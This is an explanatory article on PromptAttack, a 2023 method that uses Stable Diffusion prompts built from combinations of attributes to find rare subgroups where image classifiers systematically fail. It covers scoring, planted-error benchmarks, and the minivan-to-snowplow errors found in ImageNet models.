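# PromptAttack: finding an image classifier's systematic errors on rare subgroups (Metzen et al., ICCV 2023)

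## The problem and how PromptAttack works

PromptAttack is a method for finding situations in which an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into fixed classes such as "minivan" or "snowplow", repeatedly makes the same mistake. A tester lists the conditions that matter, such as weather, colour and viewpoint, and software combines them into short scene descriptions. A text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, produces several images of each scene, and the classifier labels them. Descriptions for which the classifier mislabels most of the images point to weaknesses that ordinary test photographs may never expose.

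Jan Hendrik Metzen, Robin Hutmacher, N. Grace Hua, Valentyn Boreiko and Dan Zhang presented PromptAttack in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. All five worked at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Boreiko was also at the University of Tübingen. Metzen left Bosch in August 2024 and now works on pretraining language models at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

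PromptAttack is called an attack because it resembles an adversarial attack, a deliberate search for inputs that break a model, except that it searches over prompts (the written descriptions) instead of pixels. Two attacks on language models have the same name but are otherwise unrelated. *PromptAttack* (2022) describes a search for trigger words that cause a language model to make wrong predictions, and *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) describes a way to get a language model to write the inputs that mislead it.

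### Why a good average can hide a bad failure

If ten of the 10,000 photographs in a test set show the same unusual situation, a classifier that gets all ten wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to miss. If the test set has no photographs of that situation, the classifier's errors on it don't affect the measured accuracy.

Shortcuts are one known cause of such pockets of failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier can identify them by detecting grass, but this rule fails for a cow on a beach. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the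 scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did well at the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly at new ones. Testing on new images from the same source doesn't reveal a shortcut, because those images contain the same coincidences and the shortcut gives the same answers as the intended rule.

Rare scenes become a bigger problem when conditions change. A scene that made up one training picture in a thousand may become common once a carmaker sells its vehicles in a country with long winters. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect of a change of setting using wildlife photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. Their classifier misidentified 19% of the animals at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites in the same region, although the mix of species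 was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20% but did not close the gap.

Making models bigger has not solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models that match images with text. It compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, with its accuracy on the worst of eight subgroups of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object could mislead the model. Two models with nearly identical ImageNet scores, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst subgroups. Across all 194 models, size was almost unrelated to worst-subgroup accuracy (rank correlation 0.05).

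A subgroup here is a set of images that share a describable combination of attributes, such as small orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest. Metzen and colleagues call a subgroup a systematic error when the classifier has a high probability of misclassifying its members and people can recognise what most of the members have in common. The second condition is practical, because engineers can collect or generate more training images of a subgroup they can describe, whereas a set of unrelated misclassified images gives them little to work with.

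### Earlier ways of looking for such errors

The older approach starts from real, labelled images and looks for clusters of mistakes. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2022) uses the numerical representation of each image in a network's final hidden layer, where similar images lie close together. It searches this representation for compact regions of high loss. A person then has to look at the images in a region and work out what they share. In a dataset of faces, one region held profile views and another held mostly young children. For image models, d'Eon et al. chose regions covering 2% of the data, because regions of around 0.1% were too selective to show a common trait. Many subgroups that matter for safety are far rarer than 2%.

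Domino, also from 2022, adds a text description to each cluster of errors. As Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* explains, it uses a model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, to place images and text in one shared space, and then labels each cluster with the nearest phrase. In a test on 1,235 classifiers, each trained to have a known weak spot, Domino found 36% of the weak spots. More recently, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts images by which regions contribute to a shortcut, and finds groups with differing error rates. All these methods depend on the images one already has, so they cannot find a failure on orange minivans in snow if the collection contains no such images.

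Generating the test images avoids this problem. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) prompted a generator for realistic photographs of a fly, kept the ones that a standard ImageNet classifier classified as a bee, had a captioning model describe them, and generated new images from the captions. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the rate of fly-to-bee mistakes roughly 500-fold, from 0.0014% to 0.72%. The main advantage of this open-ended search is that nobody had to think of the flower beforehand. But the team generated images until they had 20 fly-to-bee mistakes, which takes about 1.4 million images at the starting rate. The search also starts with images generated from the class name alone, which seldom show rare scenes.

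*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), developed at the same time as PromptAttack, used a list of 23 changes fixed in advance, such as "in the grass" or "in the water". It generated images of ImageNet-style objects with one change at a time.

PromptAttack also starts from conditions that people set in advance, but it combines them. A classifier may handle orange minivans, snow and rear views separately and still fail when all three occur together, as the minivan test later confirmed. Because the conditions go directly into the prompt, the method doesn't need labelled photographs or a captioning model, and the tester knows exactly which scenes the test covered. But it can only find failures involving attributes that someone thought to list.

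### From a list of attributes to a set of pictures

The first step belongs to domain experts, who write down the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving and means the stated range of conditions in which a system must work. In PromptAttack the ODD is a list of attributes, or semantic dimensions, with a handful of values each, and a subgroup is one choice of value for every attribute. For minivans the authors chose 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds. Some of the "values" are neutral: size, colour and weather each include a blank, which leaves the matter to the generator, and one background is simply the word "background". Even this modest list yields

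$$4 \times 4 \times 13 \times 6 \times 15 = 18{,}720$$

subgroups. At 16 images each, a complete test would take 299,520 images, and every further attribute multiplies the number again.

Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, reduces the number of subgroups to test. Instead of testing every full combination, it requires only that every combination of values from any *t* attributes occur in at least one tested subgroup. With *t* = 3 ("3-wise" testing), some subgroup must contain orange, snowy and forest, and some subgroup must contain rear, small and orange, but a single subgroup can satisfy both requirements. Each minivan subgroup covers ten triples, because there are ten ways to pick three attributes out of five. The ODD contains 4,618 triples.

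Any 3-wise set needs at least 1,170 subgroups. The three attributes with the most values are colour, weather and background, which form 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 triples. Each subgroup has one value of each, so it covers only one of these triples. Metzen and colleagues tested 1,230 subgroups, close to the minimum, using 19,680 images, about a fifteenth of the full number.

Savings can be far larger when attributes have few values each. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, earlier work at Bosch by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, describes a traffic scene with ten such attributes and 9,216 permissible combinations. Covering every pair of values took 21 test scenes, and covering every triple took 73. When 21 scenes were chosen at random instead, they missed about 28 of the 321 pairs on average.

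The argument for testing only small combinations comes from experience with software. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in its research summary *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. Several studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught, though NIST adds that this is no guarantee. The evidence also comes from conventional programs, in which a particular condition typically triggers a particular fault. In a neural network, all five attributes can each shift the probabilities a little in the same direction, and I know of no rule that limits this combined effect to three attributes.

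The guarantee covers triples of attribute values, not whole subgroups. Orange, snowy and forest can occur with sixteen pairings of viewpoint and size, and 3-wise testing has to include only one of them. With 1,230 subgroups spread over 1,170 triples of colour, weather and background, at least 1,110 of those triples occur exactly once. If a classifier fails on orange minivans in snowy forests only when they are small and seen from the rear, the test may well miss the failure because it included only a huge one seen from the front. Results on a similar subgroup can still hint at the failure if it fades gradually as the attributes change, but about 93% of the five-attribute combinations go untested. Covering every combination of four attribute values would take at least 4,680 subgroups.

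PromptAttack turns each chosen subgroup into text by filling in a prompt template, a sentence with gaps. For the example above, the prompt is "rear view of small orange (minivan:1.5) in front of snowy forest". The 1.5 gives extra weight to the word "minivan" in the generator's encoding of the text, so a minivan is more likely to appear. Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, then generates 16 images for the prompt, and the classifier assigns each image a probability for every class. PromptAttack then turns these probabilities into one score per subgroup and ranks the subgroups by it.

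### Scoring a subgroup

Write $f(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier $f$ gives to class $y$ on image $x$, and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The subgroup risk is the expected loss over images $x$ and their true classes $y$ within subgroup $z$:

$$R_f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y \mid z)}\, L(f(\cdot \mid x), y)$$

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. In thick fog a picture may show a shape that could be a minivan or a pickup, and no classifier can do better than guess. The baseline risk is the loss of an ideal classifier that reports the true probability of each class:

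$$R_B(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y \mid z)}\, L(p(\cdot \mid x,z), y)$$

Subgroups are ranked by $R(z) = R_f(z) - R_B(z)$, the part of the loss the classifier could have avoided. A subgroup near the top counts as a systematic error if its risk is "sufficiently high". The definition sets no threshold, so the tester has to choose one.

PromptAttack uses two losses. For errors in general, the loss is 1 minus the probability of the source class $\tilde{y}$, the class named in the prompt, so $L = 1 - f(\tilde{y} \mid x)$. For misclassification into a particular target class $y^{(t)}$, the loss is the probability of that class, $L = f(y^{(t)} \mid x)$. If a classifier gives a picture of a minivan 70% for minivan, 25% for snowplow and 5% for everything else, the general error loss is 0.30 and the loss for the target "snowplow" is 0.25. The same 16 images can be used for every target class because the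 classifier returns all the probabilities at once.

Nobody can compute these risks as they stand, and Metzen and colleagues make four approximations to get a usable number.

1. **Finite samples.** A small number of images stands in for all the images in the subgroup. This assumes that 16 pictures are enough to tell a bad subgroup from a harmless one.

2. **Synthetic images.** Generated pictures stand in for photographs, because photographs of rare subgroups are scarce and seldom come with the right annotations. This assumes that the generator's minivans in snow resemble real ones in every respect that matters to the classifier.

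3. **A fixed source class.** The prompt names the class, and the method takes that name as the true label of every picture. This assumes that the generator drew what the prompt asked for. It also narrows the question: a run on minivans measures how often the classifier misses minivans, and gives no information about other vehicles that it mistakes for them.

4. **Negligible baseline risk.** The authors choose subgroups in which the class should be unambiguous, set $R_B$ to zero and rank by $R_f$ alone. This assumes that a sensible observer would have no doubt about any of the pictures.

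The second assumption can fail in ways that are hard to spot. When Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a plate in the grass, an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results, mainly because almost all the generated plates were empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. On generated plates that matched ImageNet's, moving to grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, whereas accuracy on empty plates was 6%. A tester who trusted the prompt would have blamed the grass for a serious weakness on empty plates.

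A generator can also miss the subgroup, drawing a minivan in the wrong weather, or miss the class and draw no minivan at all. Such an out-of-class image is especially awkward, because a classifier that correctly answers "snowplow" then gets a high loss for it. Careful wording of the prompts reduces the number of bad images. To limit the damage from the rest, the authors replace the average with the median:

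$$R_f(z) \approx \operatorname{median}_{i}\, L(f(\cdot \mid x_i), \tilde{y})$$

The median loss of 16 images is halfway between the eighth and ninth largest losses. Suppose three images mistakenly show snowplows instead of minivans and have a loss of 0.98, while the other thirteen show minivans, are correctly classified, and have a loss of 0.02. The average loss is 0.20, enough to raise a false alarm, but the median is only 0.02.

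The median can also hide a real failure. Suppose all 16 pictures show good minivans, and the classifier gets 7 confidently wrong, with a loss of 0.98 each, and 9 confidently right, with a loss of 0.02 each. The eighth and ninth losses are both 0.02, so the estimated risk is 0.02, although the classifier has failed on 44% of the pictures. The mean loss would be 0.44. With 8 wrong the median rises to 0.50, and with 9 wrong to 0.98. Drawing more images does not fix this, because confident errors on a minority of images barely affect the median of a large sample either.

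For a particular target class the median is stricter still, since a confident classifier has to assign about half the pictures to the same wrong class before the score moves. If its mistakes are spread evenly over three classes, it can misclassify every picture while the score for each target class stays near zero, and only the general error score reveals the failure. The median misses fewer failures when the classifier is less confident, because middling probabilities on most of the pictures do move it. This happened with the minivans, where subgroups with misclassification rates of only about a quarter still ranked highest.

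## Cars with planted errors: can the method find what is known to be there?

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's systematic errors, so a tester cannot tell how many PromptAttack missed. Metzen told ICCV Daily (2023), the conference's magazine, that other works often "just showcase examples" of such errors. Examples show that a method can find errors, but not how often it does. Metzen's team therefore ran two controlled tests on pictures of cars. They first checked whether the generated images cover the whole ODD. They then planted a known error in a classifier and checked how high PromptAttack ranked it.

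### Do the images cover every subgroup?

Both tests use a small ODD with five colours (black, white, red, green, blue), five backgrounds (forest, desert, city, mountain, beach) and four types of car (van, SUV, sedan, cabriolet), which gives 100 subgroups. For the coverage test, Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images, split equally among the subgroups, with prompts such as "An image of a red van car with a forest background". They generated another 40,000 with the plain prompt "An image of a car". They then used CLIP to classify the colour, background and car type in every image.

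If coverage were even, each subgroup would have a share of 0.01. With the subgroup prompts, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 0.005 for all 100 subgroups. With the plain prompt, the upper end for the rarest subgroup was below 0.0001. One matching image in 40,000 would put that upper end at about 0.00014, so CLIP detected practically no images of this subgroup. At a share of 0.0001, a tester would need about 160,000 plain-prompt images to collect 16 examples. The comparison is aimed at the open-ended search of Wiles and colleagues, but it applies only to the first round, because later rounds use more specific prompts.

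CLIP assigned about 89% of the subgroup-prompted images to the intended subgroup, and at least 85% for each subgroup. Some of the 11% disagreement may be due to errors by CLIP, which has to choose one of the five colours even for a silver car. CLIP may also accept some images that a person would reject.

Cars in plain colours are also an easy case. If the three attributes go wrong independently, 89% means that each is right about 96% of the time, and five equally easy attributes would all be right in only about 82% of images. Image generators do much worse on unusual requests. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired hundreds of objects with hundreds of attributes, generated 25 images per prompt and used a vision-language model to check them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a success rate below 80% on 84% of the tested prompts that asked for an object with just one attribute. The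 failures included sitting zebras and dusty chopsticks.

### How to plant an error

The usual way to plant an error is to train a classifier on manipulated data, as the Domino team did. Each classifier needs its own training run, and it doesn't always learn the error. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues mislabelled chosen groups of real photographs, and the classifier learned all the intended errors in only 65 of 90 set-ups.

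Metzen and colleagues plant the errors without any training. They start with a car-or-truck classifier built from CLIP, which compares an image with the texts "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck" and picks the better match. To make it fail on red vans in forests, for example, they add three more texts, one each for the colour, the background and the car type. They use only the lowest of the image's similarities to these three texts, which is high only if the image matches all three.

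The classifier now has three numbers: the similarity to "car", the similarity to "truck" and the planted minimum. It multiplies each by 100 (the "temperature") and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. It labels the image a truck if the truck and planted probabilities together exceed the car probability.

Here is an example with invented similarities for two images:

| | Red van in a forest | Red van in a desert |
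|---|---|---|
| "an image of a car" | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| "an image of a truck" | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| "An image of a red car" | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| "An image of a car with forest background" | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| "An image of a van" | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Planted minimum | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| Probability of "car" | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier's answer | truck | car |

For the van in the forest, the calculation is

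$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{26}}{e^{26} + e^{22} + e^{26.5}} \approx 0.37$$

The desert van matches the forest text less well. This lowers the minimum to 0.245, replaces $e^{26.5}$ with $e^{24.5}$, and raises the car probability to 0.81. PromptAttack's loss is therefore 0.63 for the first image and 0.19 for the second.

PromptAttack then generates images for all 100 subgroups and ranks the subgroups by their median loss. Ideally, the planted subgroup comes first. A random ranking would put it at position 50.5 on average. Eleven other subgroups share two of its three attributes, so the method has to distinguish the planted subgroup from similar ones. Metzen and colleagues repeated the test with 20 different planted combinations.

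### Which settings matter

With only a few images per subgroup, the score depends too much on chance, but with 16 the ranking was already close to the best the team achieved. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues measured how often a generator draws what the prompt asks for, their estimates levelled off after about 15 images.

Image quality mattered less than the team expected. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in steps, and five steps worked well even though the pictures looked considerably worse than with 20. That makes sense here because the planted error depends only on colour, background and car type, which are visible in a crude picture. A real classifier may also react to fine texture, so the result doesn't show that crude pictures are enough in general. The team used 20 steps in its later experiments.

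Giving the word "car" a weight of 1.5 in the prompt worked better than the default of 1.0, but much higher weights distorted the images. Metzen et al. think the extra weight makes the generator draw cars more reliably, although their sample images show no obvious difference between 1.0 and 1.5.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 greatly outperformed the newer versions 2 and 2.1. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to better attribute binding, which means giving each property to the right object. In the newer versions' pictures, the car's colour leaks into the background, and vans are often partly white. A reddish forest matches the forest text less well, and a partly white van matches "red car" less well. Either flaw lowers the planted minimum, so the planted error may not be triggered. Version 1.5 may also have an advantage when the classifier under test is built from CLIP, because it uses CLIP's own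 text encoder and the newer versions use a different one.

### Why natural errors may be harder to find

A planted error coincides exactly with one of the 100 subgroups. A natural error might depend on something nobody listed, such as a roof rack, or affect only some of the images in several subgroups. In either case no single subgroup would stand out as clearly. Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether planted errors differ from natural ones.

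Each of the 20 classifiers also has only one planted error. When Plumb and colleagues tested four methods that search labelled images, all four found a smaller share of the errors as the number per classifier rose from one to three, often because they merged several errors into one. PromptAttack is less likely to merge errors because it scores every subgroup separately. But a tester who doesn't know how many errors there are still has to decide how far down the ranking to look, and a benchmark with one known error per classifier gives little guidance on that.

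Results on artificial images can also be too optimistic. The same four methods found between 43% and 88% of the planted errors in pictures of simple shapes, but only 9% to 48% in real photographs, even under a more lenient definition of success. The PromptAttack benchmark contains no photographs, so it doesn't test the assumption that generated cars can stand in for real ones. It also doesn't evaluate combinatorial testing, because the team ranked all 100 subgroups instead of a selection. The benchmark does support the claim that 16 images are usually enough to rank a subgroup with a planted error near the top, provided the error matches a listed subgroup and the generator draws that subgroup faithfully.

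### Do newer image generators make better tests?

The poor results with Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 were an early sign that newer generators aren't always better for this purpose, although Metzen told ICCV Daily that the approach "will automatically benefit from progress in text-to-image models".

Newer generators usually follow prompts more closely. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of one-attribute prompts with a success rate below 80% fell from 84% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 72% for SDXL Turbo, a 2023 model. Unusual combinations remain difficult for later models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato when the prompt specified a pink one, and FLUX.1 often failed to draw a grey camera. Such failures matter for PromptAttack because it is designed to request images of rare combinations.

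Closer prompt-following seems to have made generated images less useful as training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training images for 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025, using only the class names as prompts. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs. Accuracy was 45.5% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.9% with images from Qwen-Image, released in August 2025. The same classifier reached 73.0% when trained on real photographs. Models that scored higher on prompt-following tended to produce worse training data, mainly because their images were less varied and had less realistic texture.

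These figures concern training, whereas PromptAttack uses generated images only for testing. A training set has to show the full variety of a class, but a single test image can be useful if it shows a plausible scene that the classifier gets wrong. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained a classifier on real photographs and tested it on generated images, which is closer to what PromptAttack does. Images from newer image generators were increasingly easy for it to classify.

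PromptAttack benefits if more of the images clearly show the requested class, because fewer of the classifier's apparent errors will then come from the generator. But the test can also become too easy. Many of the newer images show the object clearly in the centre of the frame, against a plain or blurred background. A classifier that fails on a half-hidden minivan in a cluttered street may classify such an image correctly.

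More specific prompts may make the images harder to classify. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) filled a template with different backgrounds, viewpoints, lighting and poses, much as PromptAttack does, and generated images with FLUX.2, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. All 17 classifiers they tested, trained on real photographs of the ten classes, did worse on the generated images. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points; a ResNet-50, for example, fell from 93.7% to 84.7%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of harder scenes from that of unnatural-looking images, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. Still, it suggests that testers should compare a subgroup's error rate with the rate on ordinary generated images rather than on photographs.

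Images from newer generators still carry traces of the model that made them. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of four leading open models had generated an image, and it was right 100% of the time on new prompts. People who had to choose between two models were right only 63% of the time. An image can look fine to a person and still have a texture from its generator that affects the classifier under test. Such a quirk is a less likely explanation for a failure that also appears with a second, unrelated generator.

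Good accuracy on generated images doesn't guarantee good accuracy on real ones either. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately built a classifier with an error rate of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, fewer errors on generated images tended to go with fewer on real ones. That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that error rates on generated and real images agree for each rare subgroup.

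Low variety is a particular problem for PromptAttack because it generates all 16 images of a subgroup from the same prompt. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Never Too Late* that current models produce surprisingly similar images when given the same prompt repeatedly. Suppose a classifier fails on 70% of the minivan designs that could appear in some scene. With 16 independently chosen designs, it would make at least nine errors, enough for a high median loss, about 93% of the time. But if the generator draws nearly the same van 16 times, the classifier will get almost all of them right or almost all wrong, and the test will miss the problem 30% of the time.

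Testers can recover some of the variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that long, detailed captions made the images more diverse, though the texture hardly improved. Harrington and colleagues adjust the generator's random starting noise so that the images differ more. The simplest change to PromptAttack would be to describe each subgroup with several prompts instead of one, adding details that the ODD leaves open.

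Better prompt-following makes PromptAttack more likely to test the intended scene, but lower diversity means it tests fewer versions of that scene. Rerunning the planted-error benchmark with a newer generator would take only 1,600 images, because all 20 classifiers can score the same ones. However, the rerun would measure only the benefit of better prompt-following and not the harm from lower diversity, because 16 nearly identical images of a red van in a forest would all trigger the planted error.

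## Errors found in ImageNet classifiers: minivans and people

After the tests with planted errors, Metzen and colleagues applied PromptAttack to seven publicly available classifiers whose weaknesses nobody had listed in advance. They tested five on pictures of minivans and two on pictures of people.

### Minivans mistaken for other vehicles

All five vehicle classifiers were trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which analyze a picture by combining small local patterns. ConvNeXt-B is the newest of the three. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to each other.

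The team looked for minivans that these classifiers mistook for one of eleven other vehicles, including fire engines, tow trucks and golf carts. They left out the classes most closely related to minivans because they can look so similar that a mistake means little.

ConvNeXt-B and ResNet50 each recognised 96% of the minivans generated from a neutral prompt, which specified no particular size, colour or weather. Three of the prompts that PromptAttack found caused many more errors. Each percentage below is the share of 400 generated images that received the wrong label.

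| Scene in the prompt | Wrong label | Classifier with more errors | Another classifier, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | snowplow | VGG16: 25% | ConvNeXt-B: 1% |
| Front view, sunny, people | pickup | ViT-L/32: 24% | ResNet50: 15% |
| Front view, large, green, lightning, house | police van | ResNet50: 17% | ViT-B/16: 5% |

The larger samples matter because PromptAttack compares 1,230 subgroups for each classifier and wrong label, and the highest of so many scores is partly luck when each is based on 16 images. A rate measured on 400 images is much less affected. The orange minivan in the snowy forest was also the top-ranked subgroup for snowplow errors in three of the five classifiers (VGG16 and both vision transformers), which is some further evidence that the result is not just luck.

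### Why combinations matter

To see whether a single attribute caused the error, the team started with a rear view of a minivan and changed the other attributes one at a time. ViT-B/16 labelled 3% of the images as snowplows when the scene was snowy, and almost none when the minivan was small, orange or in front of a forest. With all four changes together, it labelled 30% of 1,000 images as snowplows. A test that changes one attribute at a time, like the one by Vendrow and colleagues, would have missed most of this problem.

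The team did not report error rates for pairs or triples of these attributes, so orange and snow might cause most of the errors without the forest or the small size. They did run a variance analysis (functional ANOVA) on the scores of the subgroups. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores one could predict from only some of the attributes. For a set of attributes $U$, the share is

$$\text{share}(U) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\text{average score for each combination of values in } U\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(\text{score of each subgroup}\big)}$$

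Suppose the only attributes are colour (orange or blue) and weather (snowy or sunny). Orange minivans in snow have a snowplow score of 0.3, and the other three combinations have a score of 0. The average score is then 0.15 for orange and 0 for blue, so colour alone explains a third of the variance. Weather alone explains another third. The remaining third comes from the combination of the two, because the error occurs only when the minivan is orange and the weather is snowy.

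Colour and background together explained a large share of the variance in police-van errors but little of the variance in snowplow errors. Explaining most of the snowplow variance took at least three attributes. This doesn't prove that the three have to occur together, because three attributes that each add a little on their own would give the same result. ViT-B/16's jump from 3% to 30% is stronger evidence of a combined effect.

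Metzen and colleagues suggest that classifiers may mistake minivans for snowplows because snowy forests appear behind snowplows more often than behind minivans, snowplows are more often orange, and a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plow. They did not test this explanation, and it fits only some of their results. The top-ranked subgroup for snowplow errors was large black minivans on a snowy street for ResNet50, and huge purple minivans seen from the front in a snowy field for ConvNeXt-B. Snow is the only attribute that the top subgroups of all five classifiers share.

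Backgrounds and nearby objects can mislead ImageNet classifiers in this way. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes real photographs of bird feeders that four classifiers, including ConvNeXt-B, labelled as hummingbirds, although no hummingbird was present. The four also labelled graffiti as freight cars. The collection includes only pictures that all four classifiers got wrong, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A similar test for snowplows would use photographs of snowy forests without any vehicle.

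### Do the images really show minivans?

Many orange vehicles in snowy places are snowplows, so the generator might have drawn some even though the prompt asked for minivans. In that case, the classifier would have been right to label them snowplows. Metzen and colleagues respond that ConvNeXt-B classified 99% of the same images as minivans. This is good evidence that the images do show minivans, because otherwise ConvNeXt-B would have to be mistaking snowplows for minivans.

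The argument works less well for prompts that every classifier does badly on. The front view with "sunny people" had the highest general error score of all tested subgroups for three of the five classifiers, including ConvNeXt-B. Agreement between classifiers then can't show whether the images are at fault. PromptAttack acknowledges that false alarms can't be reliably identified without something like a person checking the images, but takes the view that careful prompts prevented them here.

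False alarms, in which the generated image doesn't show the intended object, can be common. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw pizzas and teddy bears, and searched for images that VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, got wrong. Two people judged each image. Of the images both accepted as valid, 86% to 93% of the supposed pizzas were still pizzas. Only 49% to 56% of the supposed teddy bears were still teddy bears, so about half of these apparent teddy-bear errors were false alarms.

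Their search altered each image until the classifier failed, which made the object itself more likely to change. PromptAttack doesn't alter images this way, but it ranks prompts by how strongly the classifier's predictions conflict with them, so prompts that the generator regularly renders incorrectly will also rank high.

An image generator is unlikely to draw the wrong object when the prompt is simple. Wiles and colleagues found that theirs did so 1.45% of the time when the prompt was unambiguous. More complicated scenes caused stranger failures. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

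To rule out false alarms, a tester only has to check the images behind the reported errors. For the ten top-ranked subgroups, with 16 images each, that means checking 160 images rather than thousands, which, as ICCV Daily points out, nobody can screen by hand. *ImageNet-D* (2024) describes a similar check, in which the researchers collected generated images that several classifiers got wrong and then had people remove the ones that didn't show the right object.

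Software can do part of this work. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues tested a dog classifier with an approach based on PromptAttack (*Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, 2024). They kept an image only if CLIP matched it to its own prompt better than to the prompts of the other 1,031 subgroups. For some subgroups they had to generate hundreds of images to get 50 that passed. But such a filter may also remove useful images, since other classifiers may also misclassify the dogs that CLIP fails to recognise.

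### Sixteen real images

Metzen and colleagues also looked for the snowplow error in real images. They used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, for pictures matching the prompt, then filtered the results by hand. The classifiers labelled between 6 and 8 of the remaining 16 images as snowplows, which is the best evidence that the error also occurs in real images.

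But the differences between classifiers did not carry over to the real images. ConvNeXt-B's error rate was 1% on the generated images and 38% (6 out of 16) on the real ones. Chance can't explain this gap, even with so few images, because a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would make six or more errors less than once in 100 million samples of 16 images. ConvNeXt-B still made the fewest errors, but no longer by a large margin. ResNet50 and VGG16 made the most, with 8 each, although ResNet50 had lower snowplow scores than both vision transformers on the generated images. The difference between 6 and 8 could easily be chance, so the real images don't establish a ranking either. A tester who relied on the generated images would have wrongly concluded that ConvNeXt-B hardly ever makes this mistake.

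One likely reason is that generated objects look more typical than photographed ones. A ResNet-50 tested by Wiles and colleagues failed on 0.48% of generated flies but 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs. Classifiers can also detect differences that people overlook. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), most classifiers trained to separate generated images from real ones were more than 98% accurate.

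Metzen and colleagues report no comparison group of real images, such as blue minivans in snow or orange ones in summer, so it is unclear how much the colour, the snow or the selection of the pictures contributed to the errors. The hand-filtering could matter, because 16 pictures chosen from billions may be unusual in ways nobody recorded.

Wiles and colleagues did include a comparison group. They collected 30 web images of flies and 30 of flies on flowers, and their classifier labelled none of the first group and two of the second as bees. For crayfish, adding a net raised the number of "chainlink fence" mistakes from zero to four. The weakness here is instead that the effects are so small. If flowers made no difference, both bee mistakes would still fall among the flower pictures about a quarter of the time. When the team repeated the test with a second generator, DALL-E 2, the bee mistakes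 rose from zero to nine out of 30.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024), which shares two authors with PromptAttack, later made a more systematic comparison. It tested object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, on generated scenes of cars that partly cover each other and on 600 pictures made by pasting one photographed car over another. Covering a car had similar effects in the two sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The comparison is limited to this attribute because the researchers knew of no real dataset that matched their scenes in the others.

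### When the image does not match the prompt

Some of the generated images show a minivan but not the rest of the requested scene. Metzen and colleagues published 30 misclassified images for each of the three vehicle errors, and their captions point out these mismatches. Many of the "rear" views are really side views. The images for "sunny people" often contain no people. For "lightning", the generator usually produced a scene with good lighting instead of a thunderstorm. The prompt template is partly responsible, because it puts the weather directly before the background. This works for "snowy forest" but produces odd phrases such as "lightning house".

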